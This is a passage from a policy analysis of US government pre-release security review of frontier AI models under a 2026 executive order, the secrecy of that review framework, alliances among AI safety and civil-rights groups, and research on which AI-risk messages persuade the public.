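2. A developer asks whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
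3. The developer gives the government access to that model for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, none of this may be read as a compulsory licence. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Separately, Trump told the Treasury and the security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

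The order is entirely about hacking. It does not mention bias, workers or biological weapons, which had been the most prominent warning of 2023. Biden's order had covered all four.

### What became of the review

Officials finished the framework for the review on time, and White House staff briefed technology companies on it on 4 August 2026. Participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to a press article that the AI Now Institute republished. The public did not see the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would learn the details, and Forlini (2026) reported the same in Fortune that day.

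People briefed on the framework told Axios that it excludes open-weight models and covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in highly secure storage, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to change a model that does badly.

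On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework it had finalised in August. By then, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of government power, had sued to enforce a request for records about the framework, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

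On 30 October, the government answered that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported this from the documents in the case. The records include the framework itself, a seven-page file dated 31 July, and a 24 May draft of an order on AI security.

The other 28 records are more revealing, even from their descriptions. They are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the partners cleared to receive a covered model before its release. So officials were already choosing who got early access more than a month before they had finished the rules for it. The review was therefore in use and more than a gesture. It is still unknown how many models went through it or whether officials changed anything about them.

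### What the support cost

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which abilities to look for. But Trump's order required only the tests to be classified. The White House chose to keep the rest of the framework secret, including what counts as a covered model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identified a further weakness, that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommended that research centres that already do classified work for the government, and take no money from AI developers, check the assessments. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The extra step would take time and money, but it would not expose any test questions.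 Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a comparison with banks, whose outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation.

The civilian testers' independence is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's centre is formally separate from the White House, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

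Another drawback was that the terms were voluntary. In 2023 Amodei had asked for compulsory tests before release, and Romney's proposals also involved binding oversight. Three years later, when models were far more capable, security officials had obtained a month's access to models that companies chose to hand over. The terms may be less voluntary than they look, since the government had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models within ten days of the order, and a company might not want to risk refusing. A company under informal pressure has fewer protections than one with a licence, because it can't point to published rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that nobody outside knew whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's institute depends on such sharing for much of its work.

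The ethics scholars probably found closer military ties the hardest part to accept. Khlaaf and Whittaker had already warned that rules about CBRN weapons ignored what armies do with AI. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are dangerous. It is part of the Defense Department, and civil-liberties groups know it best for mass surveillance. Advocates who want both safe models and limits on surveillance now have to rely on the agency whose surveillance they oppose.

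The charge that security support reduced attention to bias is right about Britain, where the government openly traded one for the other. It is weaker in the United States, for the reason already given about Trump's officials.

### Alliances on other grounds

Safety groups and civil-rights groups kept working together while the talk of AI-made weapons continued, which suggests that it caused no lasting break between them. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, signed a letter with the Open Markets Institute, which fights monopolies, and a Catholic social-justice lobby. The letter, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), asked Congress to finish work on AI bills that committees had already approved. Other alliances followed, for various reasons.

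| Date | Alliance | Who took part | What they agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Letter to Congress | Safety groups, an anti-monopoly group, a Catholic lobby, a software industry association | Passing AI bills with support from both parties |
| July 2025 | Letter to Trump | Groups working on civil rights, consumer protection and responsible innovation | Keeping state AI laws |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | AI scientists, former security officials, faith leaders, figures of left and right | A ban until the technology is safe and the public wants it |
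| September 2026 | Letter to Trump | 28 groups, from fair housing to free markets | Publishing the framework |
| November 2026 | Statement against Anthropic | Safety researchers, accelerationists and well-known scientists | Distrust of one company |

None of these alliances was mainly about AI-made weapons. The July 2025 letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), was about states' power to protect people from AI of any kind, and its signatories told Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". That cause suits both camps, because a federal override would remove both laws on catastrophic risk and laws on biased hiring.

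The September 2026 letter is the most interesting because the drawbacks of security support brought its signatories together. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised it with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the voice actors' association, Public Citizen and Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, signed beside the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, two groups that usually oppose regulation. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions, which lends the warning some support. A group that favours strict AI safeguards was now making the same accusation about a security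 review that ethics scholars had made against safety advocates three years earlier, when they accused them of helping the labs to capture their regulator.

Labour and ethics groups also built coalitions without the safety camp. According to the AI Now Institute, more than 90 organisations, including unions and environmental-justice groups, launched a "People's AI Action Plan" in July 2025 to oppose Trump's AI Action Plan. The institute's list of coalition members includes the American Federation of Teachers, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which would later lead the letter about the framework. The two networks overlap, but the unions have mostly organised around corporate power, and there is little sign that they need safety advocates for that.

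Like the warnings about weapons, a warning about losing control of AI attracted people outside the movement, including former security officials. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The organisers mentioned national security, but also job losses, civil liberties and extinction. The former officials were no longer in office, though, and signing did not commit anyone to spending money or changing a policy.

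In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both allies of the labour movement, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety advocates had lost the left for good. Two of the left's leading politicians had taken up the safety camp's most ambitious demand, and they were asking for much more than the White House had given those who warned about AI-made weapons.

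The statement of 18 November 2026 further separated safety advocates from the labs. The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, organised the new statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers complained that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Critics who had treated the safety movement as the labs' marketing arm would not have predicted this.

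The movement's new alliances also drew suspicion about money. Humans First, a campaign that appeals to Trump's supporters, grew out of a Center for AI Safety project and had early funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The newspaper treated those origins as a reason for doubt, much as Politico had treated the Senate fellows.

### Which messages move the public

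Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings would make ordinary people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Unlike the Zurich experiments, this test forced people to choose between risks.

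Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, which was strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about inequality, mental health and human extinction did worse, with extinction last overall. According to the abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

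This only partly supports each camp. Messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction, so advocates who switched from extinction to weapons in mid-2023 had probably chosen the more persuasive subject. But messages about weapons also did better than those about inequality, the theme closest to what the ethics scholars wanted to discuss. The messages that worked best with the public were about jobs and children, which were not the main subject of either the extinction statement or Amodei's testimony.

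The test is limited because three messages are a small sample of what could be written about a theme, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. People who say a message would make them sign a petition often don't. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and tended to think retraining was their own responsibility. The lead author works for a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, although a campaigner who wanted to defend the extinction statement would be unlikely to publish this result.

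Trippenbach and colleagues also hoped that public anger about more immediate harms could produce rules that help prevent catastrophe, such as independent audits and testing before release. They admitted that this anger might equally produce only age limits for chatbots.

Most importantly, they tested messages on voters, while the weapons warnings were aimed at officials. An argument that fails with the public can still persuade a national security adviser. Still, weapons messages did appeal to Trump voters, which suggests why a Republican administration found warnings about weapons easier to accept than warnings about bias.

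### Framing or capability?

Security officials may have been persuaded because advocates described AI as a weapon, or because AI became better at hacking. The first explanation fits the events of 2025 better, since both governments kept testing AI for weapons risks before there was good evidence that it helped anyone build a weapon. The second fits Trump's 2026 order better, because the order covered only hacking, where Mythos had just given officials a concrete example. If the advocates' description had been enough, the order should also have covered biology, which they had warned about more loudly and for longer.

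But Mythos arrived with a description attached, because Anthropic announced it as a security danger. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to vary them independently. One way would be to give several hundred congressional staff or security officials a short briefing about an AI model. Half would read about a weak model and half about a strong one. Within each half, some would read that criminals might use it as a weapon, and others that it was a defective product. The researcher would then ask whether they supported compulsory testing. The results might look like this, with imaginary figures:

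| Support for compulsory testing | Described as a defective product | Described as a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 35% |
| Strong model | 40% | 55% |

Here the weapons description adds 15 percentage points for both models, and the stronger model adds 20 points with or without that description. If the description mattered only for the stronger model, advocates in 2023 would have been making their case too early. Officials would be responding to the word "weapon" alone if the model's strength didn't matter.

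Real events mostly fall in the right-hand column, with weak models in 2023 and strong ones in 2026, so they can't show what a strong model would have achieved under another description. Comparing countries would help a little, because the same models reached Paris, London and Washington, where politicians talked about them differently. Records of how officials reached their decisions would help more. The draft order of 24 May 2026 might be one such record, but the government says it includes a discussion of legal authority and has withheld all seven pages.
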